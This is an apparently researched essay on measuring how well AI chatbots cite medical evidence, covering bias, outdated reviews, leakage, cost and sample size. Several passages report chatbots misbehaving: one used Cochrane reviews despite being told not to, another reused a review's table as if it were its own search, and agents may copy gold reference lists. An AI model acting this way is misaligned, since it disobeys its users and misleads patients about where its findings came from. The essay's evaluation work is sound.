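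Nine favourable trials out of 12 is an inconclusive result, because chance alone would produce nine or more about 18% of the time. A moderate bias therefore won't show up in one answer, and an evaluator has to combine results from many questions. She should decide beforehand what counts as favourable. A treatment might lower blood pressure in a trial without preventing heart attacks, and a chatbot could look biased or balanced depending on which outcome she picks.

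The analysis has to account for trial size. Small trials with poor results often go unpublished, so published small trials tend to report larger benefits than large ones. A chatbot that prefers large trials could therefore cite a list less favourable to the drug than the full set. If it also prefers favourable results, the two effects might cancel out in a simple comparison and hide that preference.

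The evaluator can also measure the effect of the AI's omissions by repeating the review's meta-analysis with only the trials that the AI cited. If the estimated benefit barely changes, the omissions did little damage to the main conclusion. A committee of the European Academy of Allergy and Clinical Immunology found this for one review, as described earlier. But when Cao and colleagues reran the analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews with otto-SR's studies and data, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

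Neither test can detect a bias that the set shares. If a manufacturer never published its failed trials and the reviewers couldn't obtain them, the set is too favourable to the manufacturer's product, and a chatbot that samples it evenly will pass both tests.

Much of the material for a first test already exists. Liu and colleagues have published all 720 answers and their analysis code, and Cochrane reviews report the results of the trials they combine. Someone would still have to look up who funded each of the 442 included studies and classify each one as favourable or not, without knowing which ones the chatbots had cited.

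## What happens when the set ages, or when the AI can read it?

A gold source set stops growing on its search date, but research on the question continues. Suppose reviewers searched for trials of weight-loss medicines in June 2019, and the patient with high blood pressure asks a chatbot about these medicines in October 2026. If the chatbot cites a good trial published in between, it would count as an out-of-set citation. The evaluator could switch to a review published last month, but a chatbot with web access may find that review and copy its list of sources.

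### How long a review stays current

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) estimated how long 100 reviews stayed current. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers also use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. The reviews were published between 1995 and 2005, and each combined trials of a drug, device or procedure. A review counted as out of date when new evidence appeared that was important enough to warrant an update.

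Shojania and colleagues found that the median review went out of date after 5.5 years, but 23% did so within two. For seven of the 100 reviews, the evidence that made them out of date was already available when they were published. Reviews in cardiovascular medicine, the field closest to the patient's question, went out of date at about three times the rate of the others. No feature of a review predicted whether it would go out of date within two years, so an evaluator can't simply choose reviews that will stay current.

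A list of studies can go out of date even when the review's conclusion still holds. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* follows 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. By June 2017, review teams had published an update with a new search for 293 of them (43%), and 204 of these updates contained a meta-analysis of the main outcome. Sixty added new trials to that analysis, and another 17 added trials in languages other than English. Only eight of the 204 reached a different conclusion. An evaluator who judged citations against the 2010 editions would still have marked some eligible trials as out of set.

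Guideline recommendations age too. Researchers who searched for newer evidence on 113 recommendations from four guidelines estimated that 92% were still valid after one year and 78% after four. Of the 668 related references they found, only 69 made an update necessary. The other 599 would not have changed the advice, but an AI could reasonably cite many of them and lower its precision score by doing so. Whole guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had a median life of 60 months.

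Some organisations now publish living guidelines. Altammami and colleagues define these as guidelines whose makers watch for new evidence continuously or on a schedule, and update individual recommendations when necessary. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* covers 1,182 recommendations in 26 such guidelines. The median lifespan was 739 days for all recommendations and 354 days for those about interventions. Pandemic research moved unusually fast, so living guidelines on other conditions may change less often.

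A living guideline gives the evaluator a fresher set, but the set can change between two tests. If a chatbot's recall falls from 50% in March to 40% in September, the chatbot may have got worse or the panel may have added new trials, so the evaluator has to save a dated copy of the set and score both answers against it. Living guidelines also depend on people to keep them current. None of the 47 automation studies that Altammami and colleagues reviewed demonstrated a validated system for the whole process in a working guideline programme.

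### Search date and publication date

An evaluator who wants to allow for ageing needs the review's search date, which can be much earlier than its publication date. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* measures this gap for 300 reviews indexed in MEDLINE from 2009 to 2011. The median was 8.0 months and the longest was nearly four years. The search date appeared in the full text of 271 reviews but in the abstract of only 141, so a program that reads only abstracts would miss about half the dates.

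Suppose reviewers searched on 30 June 2025, included 40 trials and published their review in February 2026. In October 2026 a chatbot cites 20 studies. Twelve are in the set, four are older studies the reviewers left out, and four are eligible trials that appeared after the search, two before the review was published and two after. The chatbot's precision depends on how the evaluator treats the four newer trials.

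| Treatment of the four newer trials | Citations scored | In the set | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all four as errors | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Drop those published after the review | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Drop those published after the search date | 16 | 12 | 75% |

The last row is the fairest, because the reviewers had no chance to judge any of the four. Recall is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, in every row.

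The correction can change which chatbot scores higher. Suppose a second chatbot cites 20 studies, all from before the search date, and 14 are in the set. Its precision is 70%, which is higher than the first chatbot's uncorrected 60% but lower than that chatbot's corrected 75%.

The second chatbot's recall of 35% is still higher than the first's 30%, but the comparison is unfair because the first chatbot used four of its 20 citations on trials that couldn't count. With the other 16, it could have reached a recall of at most 40%, while the second chatbot could have reached 50%. To compare them fairly, the evaluator can ask both for studies published before the search date, as Romanov and colleagues did when they asked for articles from before 2005. But a patient would rarely want the newest trials left out, so that prompt tests a different request from the one she would make.

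Dropping newer studies also removes any irrelevant ones among them. If all four had been irrelevant, the chatbot's precision would still have risen to 75%. The evaluator can't tell from the set whether the dropped studies were relevant, so she should report how many citations she dropped and, if there are many, ask experts to judge them. She also has to decide which date to use for each study. A trial may appear online in May, enter PubMed in July and come out in print in September. For a search on 30 June, the date the trial entered the database is the best guide to whether the reviewers could have found it.

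Ageing probably explains only a small part of the 26.7% of cited studies that Liu and colleagues found on neither of Cochrane's lists. They questioned the chatbots in July 2026 about reviews from the June and July issues, and Cochrane reviews have typically appeared about seven months after their last search. Unless these reviews took much longer to appear, only trials from roughly the preceding year could have been too new to be listed.

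Ageing matters more for *TaxoBench*, which scores research agents against expert surveys of work on language models. Its expert sets contain only papers from before each survey's publication date, but it calculates precision and F1 on everything the agent listed. Listing a relevant paper from the following year therefore lowers an agent's precision. *TaxoBench* reports that limiting the expert sets by date left every score unchanged, which was inevitable because a survey can't cite papers that don't exist yet. This check shows that the date rule doesn't inflate recall, but it doesn't measure how much newer papers lower precision.

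The makers chose highly cited surveys, which tend to be older, in a field that produces new papers very quickly. o3's precision was 29.29%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested later, had a precision of 13.73%. Newer papers may explain some of this difference because GPT-5.6 Sol had more of them to find, but its lists were also longer. To separate the two effects, someone would have to remove the later papers from both systems' lists and recalculate precision.

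### Making the newer trials the test

An evaluator can also make the newer studies the target. In *DeepEvidence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent of the same name this way. The agent searches PubMed, trial registries and databases of drugs, genes and diseases, and follows the links between them. They used Cochrane reviews whose conclusions had changed from one edition to the next. The agent received the newer edition's objectives and eligibility criteria and, where available, the list of studies in the older edition, and had to identify the trials that an update should add. The gold source set was the studies in the newer edition that weren't in the older one.

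The researchers scored the 30 trials that each system considered most plausible.

| System | Reviews with at least one correct trial | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEvidence | 90.0% | 44.14% |
| Biomni | 50.0% | 30.17% |
| ToolUniverse | 15.0% | 5.06% |
| Language models with PubMed search | 10.0% | 2.67% |

The 90% is a low bar, since one correct trial among 30 is enough. Recall is more informative, and on average DeepEvidence missed more than half of the trials the reviewers had added. Neither measures how many of its other suggestions were wrong. All four detection rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 reviews. These reviews were also unusual because their updates changed the conclusion, which rarely happens. Trials that change a conclusion are probably larger and better known than most, which would make them easier to find.

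This design rewards an agent for finding newer evidence, but it has a serious weakness because the updated reviews were already public and the agent could search PubMed, which indexes them. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the agent's success partly to its research across related systematic reviews and their citation networks, and their methods section doesn't describe any block on the updated review. If the agent opened that review, it could see the sources it was supposed to find. An average recall of 44% suggests that it didn't routinely copy the whole list, but it could have done so for some of the reviews.

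### Training data and the live web

*Leakage* is an AI's access to the gold source set. The model's training data may have contained the review, so the model can reproduce parts of the list from memory, or the AI may open the review on the web while answering.

Training exposure and web access need different precautions. A model can't have learned a review published after its knowledge cutoff, the last date its training data covers. But a model with web access can find the review as soon as it is published online. Switching off web access would prevent this, though the evaluator would then be testing memory, and the chatbot could no longer look up the newer trials.

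In the DeepEvidence test, memory seems to have mattered less than searching. ToolUniverse ran on the same model, GPT-5, and found only 5% of the added trials, so whatever GPT-5 had memorized was not enough to do well.

### What Liu and colleagues did about it

Liu and colleagues took precautions against both kinds of leakage. The chatbots' knowledge cutoffs (January 2025 for Gemini, December 2025 for ChatGPT and January 2026 for Claude) all came before the June and July 2026 issues that contained the reviews. In the prompts, the researchers also instructed the chatbots not to use systematic reviews, meta-analyses or guidelines. They then searched all 720 answers for references to Cochrane reviews.

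They found such references in 66 of Claude's 240 answers (27.5%) and in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. Eleven of the 66 named the 2026 review that the gold source set came from. The other 55 referred to an earlier edition or didn't give the edition. In 17 answers, Claude said it had used a review to find or verify primary studies, but only one named the 2026 review.

Claude didn't always follow the instruction, but its mean recall was only 37.0%, compared with 63.1% for ChatGPT, so these reviews can't have given it most of the included studies. ChatGPT's lack of violations is harder to interpret, because it may have avoided reviews or it may have read them and left them out of its answer because the prompt had ruled them out. Liu and colleagues didn't keep the chatbots' complete search histories or reasoning, and they acknowledge that a chatbot could have consulted a review without mentioning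 it.

Since all the answers are public, someone could compare Claude's recall in the 66 answers that mention a Cochrane review with its recall in the other 174. The comparison should be within each question, because Claude may have mentioned reviews mainly on topics where they are easy to find. A large difference would suggest that the reviews helped Claude, but it wouldn't be evidence about ChatGPT.

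These precautions also don't cover earlier editions of a review. Cochrane teams often update existing reviews, and an update usually keeps most of the previous edition's studies. If a 2026 review includes 40 trials and its 2021 edition included 34 of them, a model that had learned the older list could reach a recall of 85% without seeing the new one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have encountered earlier versions, but they don't say how many of the 20 reviews were updates. Readers can check this in each review's publication history.

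With that information, an evaluator could calculate recall separately for studies carried over from an older edition and for newly added ones. Higher recall on the older studies would be consistent with leakage but wouldn't prove it, because older trials have also had more time to become well known. Reviews with no earlier edition could serve as a comparison. If chatbots find the old trials included in those reviews just as often, the age of the trials is the likelier explanation.

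### Agents that found the survey

*TaxoBench* provides more direct evidence that agents find the survey the answers came from. After the original test, *TaxoBench* searched the lists from all 504 runs (seven agents on 72 surveys) for that survey's title.

They report that agents retrieved the survey in 119 runs, but that total is too high. It includes 77 for Qwen, which had only 72 runs, so some of Qwen's lists must have contained the survey more than once. The number of runs can therefore be at most 114. The other counts were ten for DeepSeek, eight each for Gemini and Perplexity, seven for Grok, five for Doubao and four for o3.

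The survey isn't part of its own reference list, so listing it doesn't raise an agent's recall. The greater risk is that an agent opens the survey and copies its references. Qwen evidently didn't do this often, because it found only 4.35% of the experts' papers despite listing the surveys more than any other agent. o3 had the highest recall and listed them least often. But an agent can read a survey without listing it, so the four recorded cases don't rule out copying by o3.

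In the later test of newer agents, the makers hid the surveys' titles and told the agents not to copy existing surveys. As with Liu and colleagues' prompts, this works only if the agents follow the instruction. None of the newer agents had a recall above about 25%, so they can't often have copied a whole list, but they could have copied part of one.

### Is finding the review cheating?

If a Cochrane team has just collected and assessed the trials on a patient's question, a good chatbot should find the review, tell her about it and use it to identify the trials. A librarian would probably do the same. Systematic reviewers also check the reference lists of earlier reviews, and this isn't considered cheating. An evaluator who wants to know how well a chatbot serves people asking about well-reviewed topics should let it read the review.

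The same behaviour spoils the test for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can find and select trials itself. A chatbot that copies 40 references has a recall of 100%, but it may be unable to tell an eligible trial from an ineligible one. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a question that nobody has reviewed. The patient may well have such a question, such as one about a drug that regulators approved last year.

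In either case, a chatbot is at fault if it copies a list and presents it as its own search, because the patient would think that two independent searches had reached the same result. Grok did something similar when it reused a table from Sollini and colleagues' review. A chatbot is also at fault if it uses reviews after the user has asked it not to, as Claude did in some of its answers to Liu and colleagues' prompts. A ban on "using" reviews is somewhat ambiguous, though, because a chatbot could take it to mean that it mustn't cite them as evidence but may still follow their references to the original trials.

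An evaluator can serve both purposes by testing the chatbot with and without access to the review. Suppose it finds 32 of the 40 trials with access (80% recall) and 16 without (40%). The 80% is the better guide for questions with a recent review, and the 40% for questions without one.

### Keeping the set out of reach

One way to withhold the answers is to use a review that its authors have finished but not yet published. In the sample of 300 reviews, the median time from the last search was 5.1 months to acceptance by a journal and 8.0 months to publication. The delay that makes a published review out of date thus often leaves a few months when the authors have settled their list and few other people can read it. An evaluator who questions the chatbots during this period gets a set that is recent and hard to copy.

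The review team has to agree to share its list early, and the evaluator has to check that the team hasn't already posted a preprint or presented the results at a conference. Each set stays secret only until the review comes out, so next year's models will need a different one. That makes it difficult to measure progress, which requires the same questions and set. Outsiders can't check the scoring until publication, but the evaluator can deposit a dated copy of the list with a third party to show that she didn't change it afterwards.

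If the review is already public, the evaluator can block the AI from opening it, but only if she controls the AI's search tool, which a commercial chatbot's ordinary website doesn't allow. She also has to block other copies of the list of included trials, which may appear in the PubMed record, a university repository, an earlier edition, a guideline that cites the review, or a later review of the same topic. Finding every copy is hard, so she should record each page the AI opens and check those pages for the list afterwards.

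A stricter version limits the AI to a closed collection of documents that ends on the search date and excludes the review and its earlier editions. The AI can't cite newer trials or read the finished list online, so this deals with both ageing and web access. However, the model still keeps what it learned in training, and a closed collection doesn't reproduce the open web that the patient's chatbot searches.

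| Gold source set | Newer trials missing from it | Exposure in training | Exposure on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review published years ago | Often many | Likely | Yes |
| Review published last month | Usually few | Earlier editions only | Yes |
| Finished review, not yet published | Usually few | Earlier editions only | Earlier editions only |
| Old review, with the review blocked | Often many | Likely | Through copies she failed to block |
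| Old review, with a closed collection | None that the AI can cite | Likely | No |

With any source set, the evaluator can check the answers for signs of copying. Suppose experts later find ten eligible trials that a review overlooked, all published before its search date and about as prominent as the included ones. A chatbot that does its own search should cite roughly the same share of both groups. If it cites 36 of the 40 included trials and none of the ten overlooked ones, it has probably read the review's list of trials.

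## What does a set cost, and which topics can it cover?

An AI can't access a newly commissioned gold source set, but creating one can take hundreds of hours of expert work. Most researchers instead reuse the included studies of a published review, which takes far less work but limits them to testing chatbots on questions that somebody has already reviewed.

### The price of a new set

*Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 published reviews from PROSPERO, a registry where review teams record their plans in advance. The average review had five authors and took 67.3 weeks from its registered start to publication, with a range of six to 186 weeks. Half the reviews included less than 1% of the records their searches returned.

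Those are calendar weeks, and most reviewers have other duties. *A new taxonomy was developed for overlap across 'overviews of systematic reviews'* converts them into about 2,700 hours by treating them as one person's full-time work. Measured and simulated hours are much lower. Borah and colleagues cite Allen and Olkin's analysis of time logs from 37 meta-analyses at a private company, which had a median of 1,110 hours and a range from 216 to 2,518. *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulations that averaged 881 and 1,312 hours. It also describes a team that tracked its own time and finished a review in 61 hours with automation tools, but the team had only 1,694 abstracts to screen and eight publications to include.

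*Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* repeats a common estimate from earlier research that the labour for one review costs $141,000. That is $127 an hour for the 1,110 hours the logs recorded, so the estimate is probably based on more hours. Canada's health research agency used to award grants of 100,000 Canadian dollars for the same kind of work.

An evaluator of AI citations can skip much of this work because she needs only the list of included studies, not their data. Allen and Olkin's average was 1,139 hours, and Bullers, Howard and colleagues note that 588 of these were spent searching, retrieving articles and building a database of the results. Later steps, such as analysis and writing, took the rest.

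Reading abstracts can take up most of the remaining time. Bentegeac and colleagues reran the PubMed searches from 66 reviews, and the median search returned 1,889 records. Reviewers screen between 0.13 and 2.88 abstracts a minute, according to Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues. At those rates, two people who each read every abstract would need 22 to 484 hours in total. Designing and running the search adds a median of 8 to 22 hours, depending on the study.

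A set for a narrow question in one database takes less time to build. The two reviewers in the dental implant study by Bencze and colleagues spent 13 and 15 hours searching for, selecting and validating articles, with only 124 records to screen. ChatGPT's deep research agent took 19 minutes, including a researcher's check of its results, but it missed more than half of the eligible articles. These times exclude work on the protocol and search terms, which the team prepared for both methods. Clark and colleagues found one study that timed the design of searches, in which people took 644 minutes and AI tools took between five and 57. They add that the AI's searches were not reliable, so the AI times don't show how long a usable set would take.

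An evaluator who asks a review team to share its list before publication also has to allow for delays. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found a median of 25.7 months between a Cochrane protocol and the finished review, and Cochrane withdrew 10% of protocols. Teams reviewing animal studies expected to take a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 months just to submit a manuscript, according to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*.

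There is no comparably reliable figure for the cost of a guideline. *When is good, good enough?* gives direct costs of up to $200,000 for an American guideline, and *A cluster randomized controlled trial comparing three methods of disseminating practice guidelines* gives up to $1 million for one from a national agency. Both repeat older sources. According to *From evidence to care delivery*, a position paper by Germany's association of medical societies (AWMF), the country's public innovation fund supported 41 guideline projects with €12.7 million in 2020 and 2021, or about €310,000 each. These are grant amounts, and the full cost may be higher.

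### What reuse still costs

A published review already contains the experts' decisions, but before software can compare them with an answer, someone has to find the list of included studies, which may be in a supplement, and extract it by hand, as Bentegeac and colleagues did. They considered only reviews that were free to read in full and explicitly listed their included studies, so their sample excluded reviews with poor reporting.

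The evaluator then groups the reports that belong to the same study and looks up their identifiers. Fewer than 5% of the articles included in those reviews had no PubMed number, and the team left them out. That saves time, but an AI that cites one of the omitted articles gets no credit for it.

Matching the AI's answers to the set can take longer than preparing the set. If Liu and colleagues spent a minute checking each of their 7,676 matched citations, they spent 128 hours in total, more than four times as long as the two dental reviewers needed to build their set. Matching time also grows with every extra chatbot, prompt and repetition, whereas the evaluator prepares the set only once.

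### Which questions have a set?

The main comparisons between AI citations and expert lists cover a small part of what people ask.

| Comparison | Gold source sets | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 Cochrane reviews | Treatments, including drugs, surgery, exercise and telehealth |
| Paris and colleagues | 5 reviews | Eye conditions |
| Chelli and colleagues | 11 reviews | Injuries and disease of the rotator cuff |
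| Bencze and colleagues | 1 manual search | Artificial intelligence in dental implant treatment |
| *MedProbeBench* | 50 reference entries | Tumours, mainly their description and diagnosis |
| *TaxoBench* | 72 surveys | Research on large language models |

Some of these topics reflect the researchers' own specialties. Bencze and colleagues chose theirs because it was new and they knew the field well enough to check ChatGPT's answer. Liu and colleagues avoided relying on their own specialties, but their topics still depended on what Cochrane publishes.

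Almost all Cochrane reviews are about treatments and other interventions. Of the 8,477 reviews that Li and colleagues counted, 8,141 (96%) were intervention reviews, 192 were about diagnosis and 21 were about prognosis. Li and colleagues had no separate category for the causes of disease. The patient with high blood pressure can expect a Cochrane review on whether a medicine helps, but probably not on how likely she is to have a stroke in the next ten years. By contrast, two thirds of the 45 questions that Blasingame and colleagues put to chatbots and medical librarians were about prognosis or causes.

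There are also fewer recent sets than treatment reviews, since 64% of all Cochrane reviews had never been updated. There may have been nothing new to add to some of them.

Reviews can leave large gaps even for a common disease. *Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* cites an analysis of lung cancer in which up-to-date reviews covered only 10% to 17% of the primary evidence. Many of the uncovered studies may address the same few questions or be too weak to matter, so the share of patients' questions that lack a review could be lower than 83% to 90%. But an evaluator who relies on current reviews would test chatbots on only a small part of the lung cancer literature.

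Funders and review organisations partly decide where the gaps are. Borah and colleagues report that Cochrane once aimed to update every review every two years but now gives priority to those it considers most clinically important. In Germany, the health ministry sets the main topics for guideline funding each year, based on proposals from the medical societies. Such priorities probably favour conditions that affect many people, although some reviews cover rare diseases, including one of the five in the eye study.

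An evaluator could test how well the available sets match real needs by comparing the number of reviews on each condition with the amount of illness it causes. She could also take a few hundred questions from a hospital library's records and count how many have a recent review. The second test is more useful for judging chatbots, because a disease with 50 reviews may have none on the question patients ask most.

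New questions have no source set at first. If regulators approved a weight-loss medicine last month, reviewers may need a year or more to publish a review, but a patient asking about it wants an answer now. Local questions may never have a source set. If the patient asks which clinics near her prescribe the medicine, the right source is probably a single web page that no review would include.

Contested questions can have too many sets, because guidelines that recommend opposite things may cite different trials. Other questions span several fields. For example, whether a health service should pay for weight-loss medicines depends on trials, economic models, law and ethics. Combining a list from each field might produce 200 trials and five legal texts, so an answer that cited none of the legal texts could still have a recall of 98%.

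Some reviews find no eligible studies, including several in Borah and colleagues' sample. Recall is then zero divided by zero, so an evaluator has to drop the review or score it another way. Dropping it removes a valuable test of whether a chatbot will tell a patient, as it should, that nobody has done the trial she asked about, or will cite weak studies instead.

### How many topics are enough?

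A chatbot's recall varies a lot from topic to topic, so an average over a few topics can be far from its average over all similar ones. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of topics)

If recall varies across topics with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 20 topics give a margin of error of 1.96 × 30 ÷ √20, or about 13 points. A chatbot with a measured average recall of 60% could plausibly have a true average from 47% to 73%. A margin of 5 points needs about 140 topics, since halving the margin takes four times as many topics.

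A standard deviation of 30 points is realistic. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's recall had a standard deviation of 29.5 points across its answers. For the PubMed searches that Bentegeac and colleagues reran, the confidence interval for mean recall was 68% to 81%, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between reviews.

Asking the same questions more often is cheaper than adding topics, but it barely helps. Suppose recall varies by 30 points between topics and by another 15 between answers to the same question. The margin then depends on both:

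margin = 1.96 × √(30² ÷ topics + 15² ÷ total answers)

| Topics | Answers per topic | Total answers | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 13.2 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 7.8 |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 5.7 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 4.2 |

The second row matches the design of Liu and colleagues, who collected 240 answers from each chatbot. Collecting 100 answers per topic instead of 12 would have narrowed the margin by a tenth of a point, while spreading the 240 answers over 120 topics would have cut it by more than half. Repeated answers still show how consistent a chatbot is, but two or three per topic may be enough for an average.

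Comparing two chatbots takes fewer topics than measuring either one precisely, because a topic that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Across 20 topics, the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini was 45.8 points, with a confidence interval of about 9 points either side. Twenty topics were plenty for a gap that size, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 70 if the differences varied as much from topic to topic.

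This also helps explain why Paris and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of their five systems. The best and worst had mean recalls of 41% and 16%, a gap of 25 points. If the differences between systems varied as much from topic to topic as they did for ChatGPT and Gemini, the margin with five topics would be about 26 points, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. (With so few topics, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78.)

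All these margins are valid only if the topics are a random sample of the questions the evaluator cares about. With the same standard deviation, the 72 surveys in *TaxoBench* would give a margin of about 7 points, but only for surveys of language-model research. Adding 70 more such surveys would narrow the margin but provide no information about medicine.

Building 140 new sets at 881 hours each would take about 123,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work for one person. Even at 28 hours per set, the total time the dental reviewers needed, the work would take 3,920 hours. Reusing existing reviews makes 140 topics feasible, but few reviews are recent enough to limit leakage. Liu and colleagues got 20 from two monthly issues. At that rate, collecting 140 would take 14 months, and companies might replace the chatbots before the test was complete.

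### Cheaper ways to build a set

The cheapest approach is to ask experts for a few studies that any good answer should cite. For the patient's question, a cardiologist might name the five most important trials of weight-loss medicines in people with high blood pressure. Nobody has to screen thousands of abstracts, and the method also works for questions that no review covers, such as one about a new drug. For a question that spans several fields, one specialist from each could name a few essential sources, which would keep the trials from far outnumbering the legal texts.

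Such short sets give crude scores for single topics, but they let the evaluator cover many more topics. Suppose there are 1,000 listed studies, each with an even chance of appearing in an answer, and the same 30-point variation between topics. The margin of error for the overall score is 13.5 points with 20 topics of 50 studies each, but about 5 points with 200 topics of five studies each.

However, the two designs measure different things. Must-cite studies have the same limits as the short lists of approved sources in *Dr. Bench*. Recall will probably be higher on them than on a complete set, because experts tend to name famous trials.

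Citation searching can extend a short list of known articles by collecting the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. Bentegeac and colleagues developed BibliZap, a free tool that automates this over two rounds and ranks the results by how often each paper turns up. They tested it on their 66 reviews, leaving each review out of the citation network so that the tool couldn't copy the review's reference list.

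| Search | Mean recall | Median records to read |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed only | 75% | 1,889 |
| PubMed, then BibliZap's top 500 | 91% | 2,388 |
| PubMed, then all BibliZap results | 97% | 8,422 |
| PubMed until the first relevant article, then BibliZap | 75% | 6,126 |
| PubMed until the third relevant article, then BibliZap | 90% | 7,198 |

Reading the top 500 results is the best use of a reader's time. At one abstract a minute, it adds about eight hours per reader and raises recall by 16 points. Reading the full list adds a median of 6,450 records, or more than 100 hours at the same speed, and finds a median of three extra studies. A searcher who starts from a single known article reads three times as many records as in the PubMed search to reach the same recall.

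These results come from the tool's developers, and the tests assumed that the reader recognised every relevant article. Citation searching is also worst at finding papers that few others cite. If a chatbot misses those papers too, a set built this way will overstate the chatbot's recall.

An AI system can also draft the list for people to check. In *Accelerating Clinical Evidence Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2024), people who screened studies with an AI system called TrialMind took 44.2% less time than people working alone and had 71.4% higher recall. Under guidance that Cochrane highlighted in March 2026, reviewers can use AI output for some tasks only after a person has carefully checked it. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a source set.

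*Computational Review of Technology-Assisted Medical Evidence Synthesis through Human-LLM Collaboration* worked on a larger scale, using several language models to find every piece of software mentioned in 7,271 Cochrane reviews. The models proposed tools, verified the proposals and reviewed their own answers. Two people then checked all the candidates within two days. The final list had 514 tools, including about 100 missing from each of five existing lists the researchers had treated as gold standards.

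The software list shows that people can check a long list of AI suggestions quickly. Checking whether a trial meets a review's criteria takes longer than recognising the name of a program, so a source set of that size would take more than two days. Checking suggestions also can't uncover anything the models failed to suggest, as with the Alzheimer's datasets that Singhal and colleagues collected from chatbots.

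Using an AI-built list to judge an AI is therefore partly circular. Suppose 60 eligible trials exist, and an AI system finds the 40 best-known ones. Experts check these 40 and correctly accept them all. A chatbot that searches in a similar way cites 30 trials, all from the 40. A librarian cites 36 eligible trials, including 16 that the AI system missed.

| | Eligible trials cited | True recall | Recall against the AI-built set | Precision against the AI-built set |
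|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Librarian | 36 | 60% | 50% | 56% |

The librarian did better work but scores worse on both measures, even though every trial in the set belongs there. Building the set with a model from a different company may reduce this bias, but it won't remove it if both models use the same search engine or tend to select the same famous trials.

To measure the problem, the evaluator could have librarians fully search a random sample of the topics, for example 20 of 140, without seeing the AI's lists. If they add only a few studies to each set, the other 120 AI-built sets are probably nearly complete too. If they add 50% more studies, as in the example, the evaluator can use the 20 improved sets to estimate how much the AI-built ones overstate each chatbot's recall.
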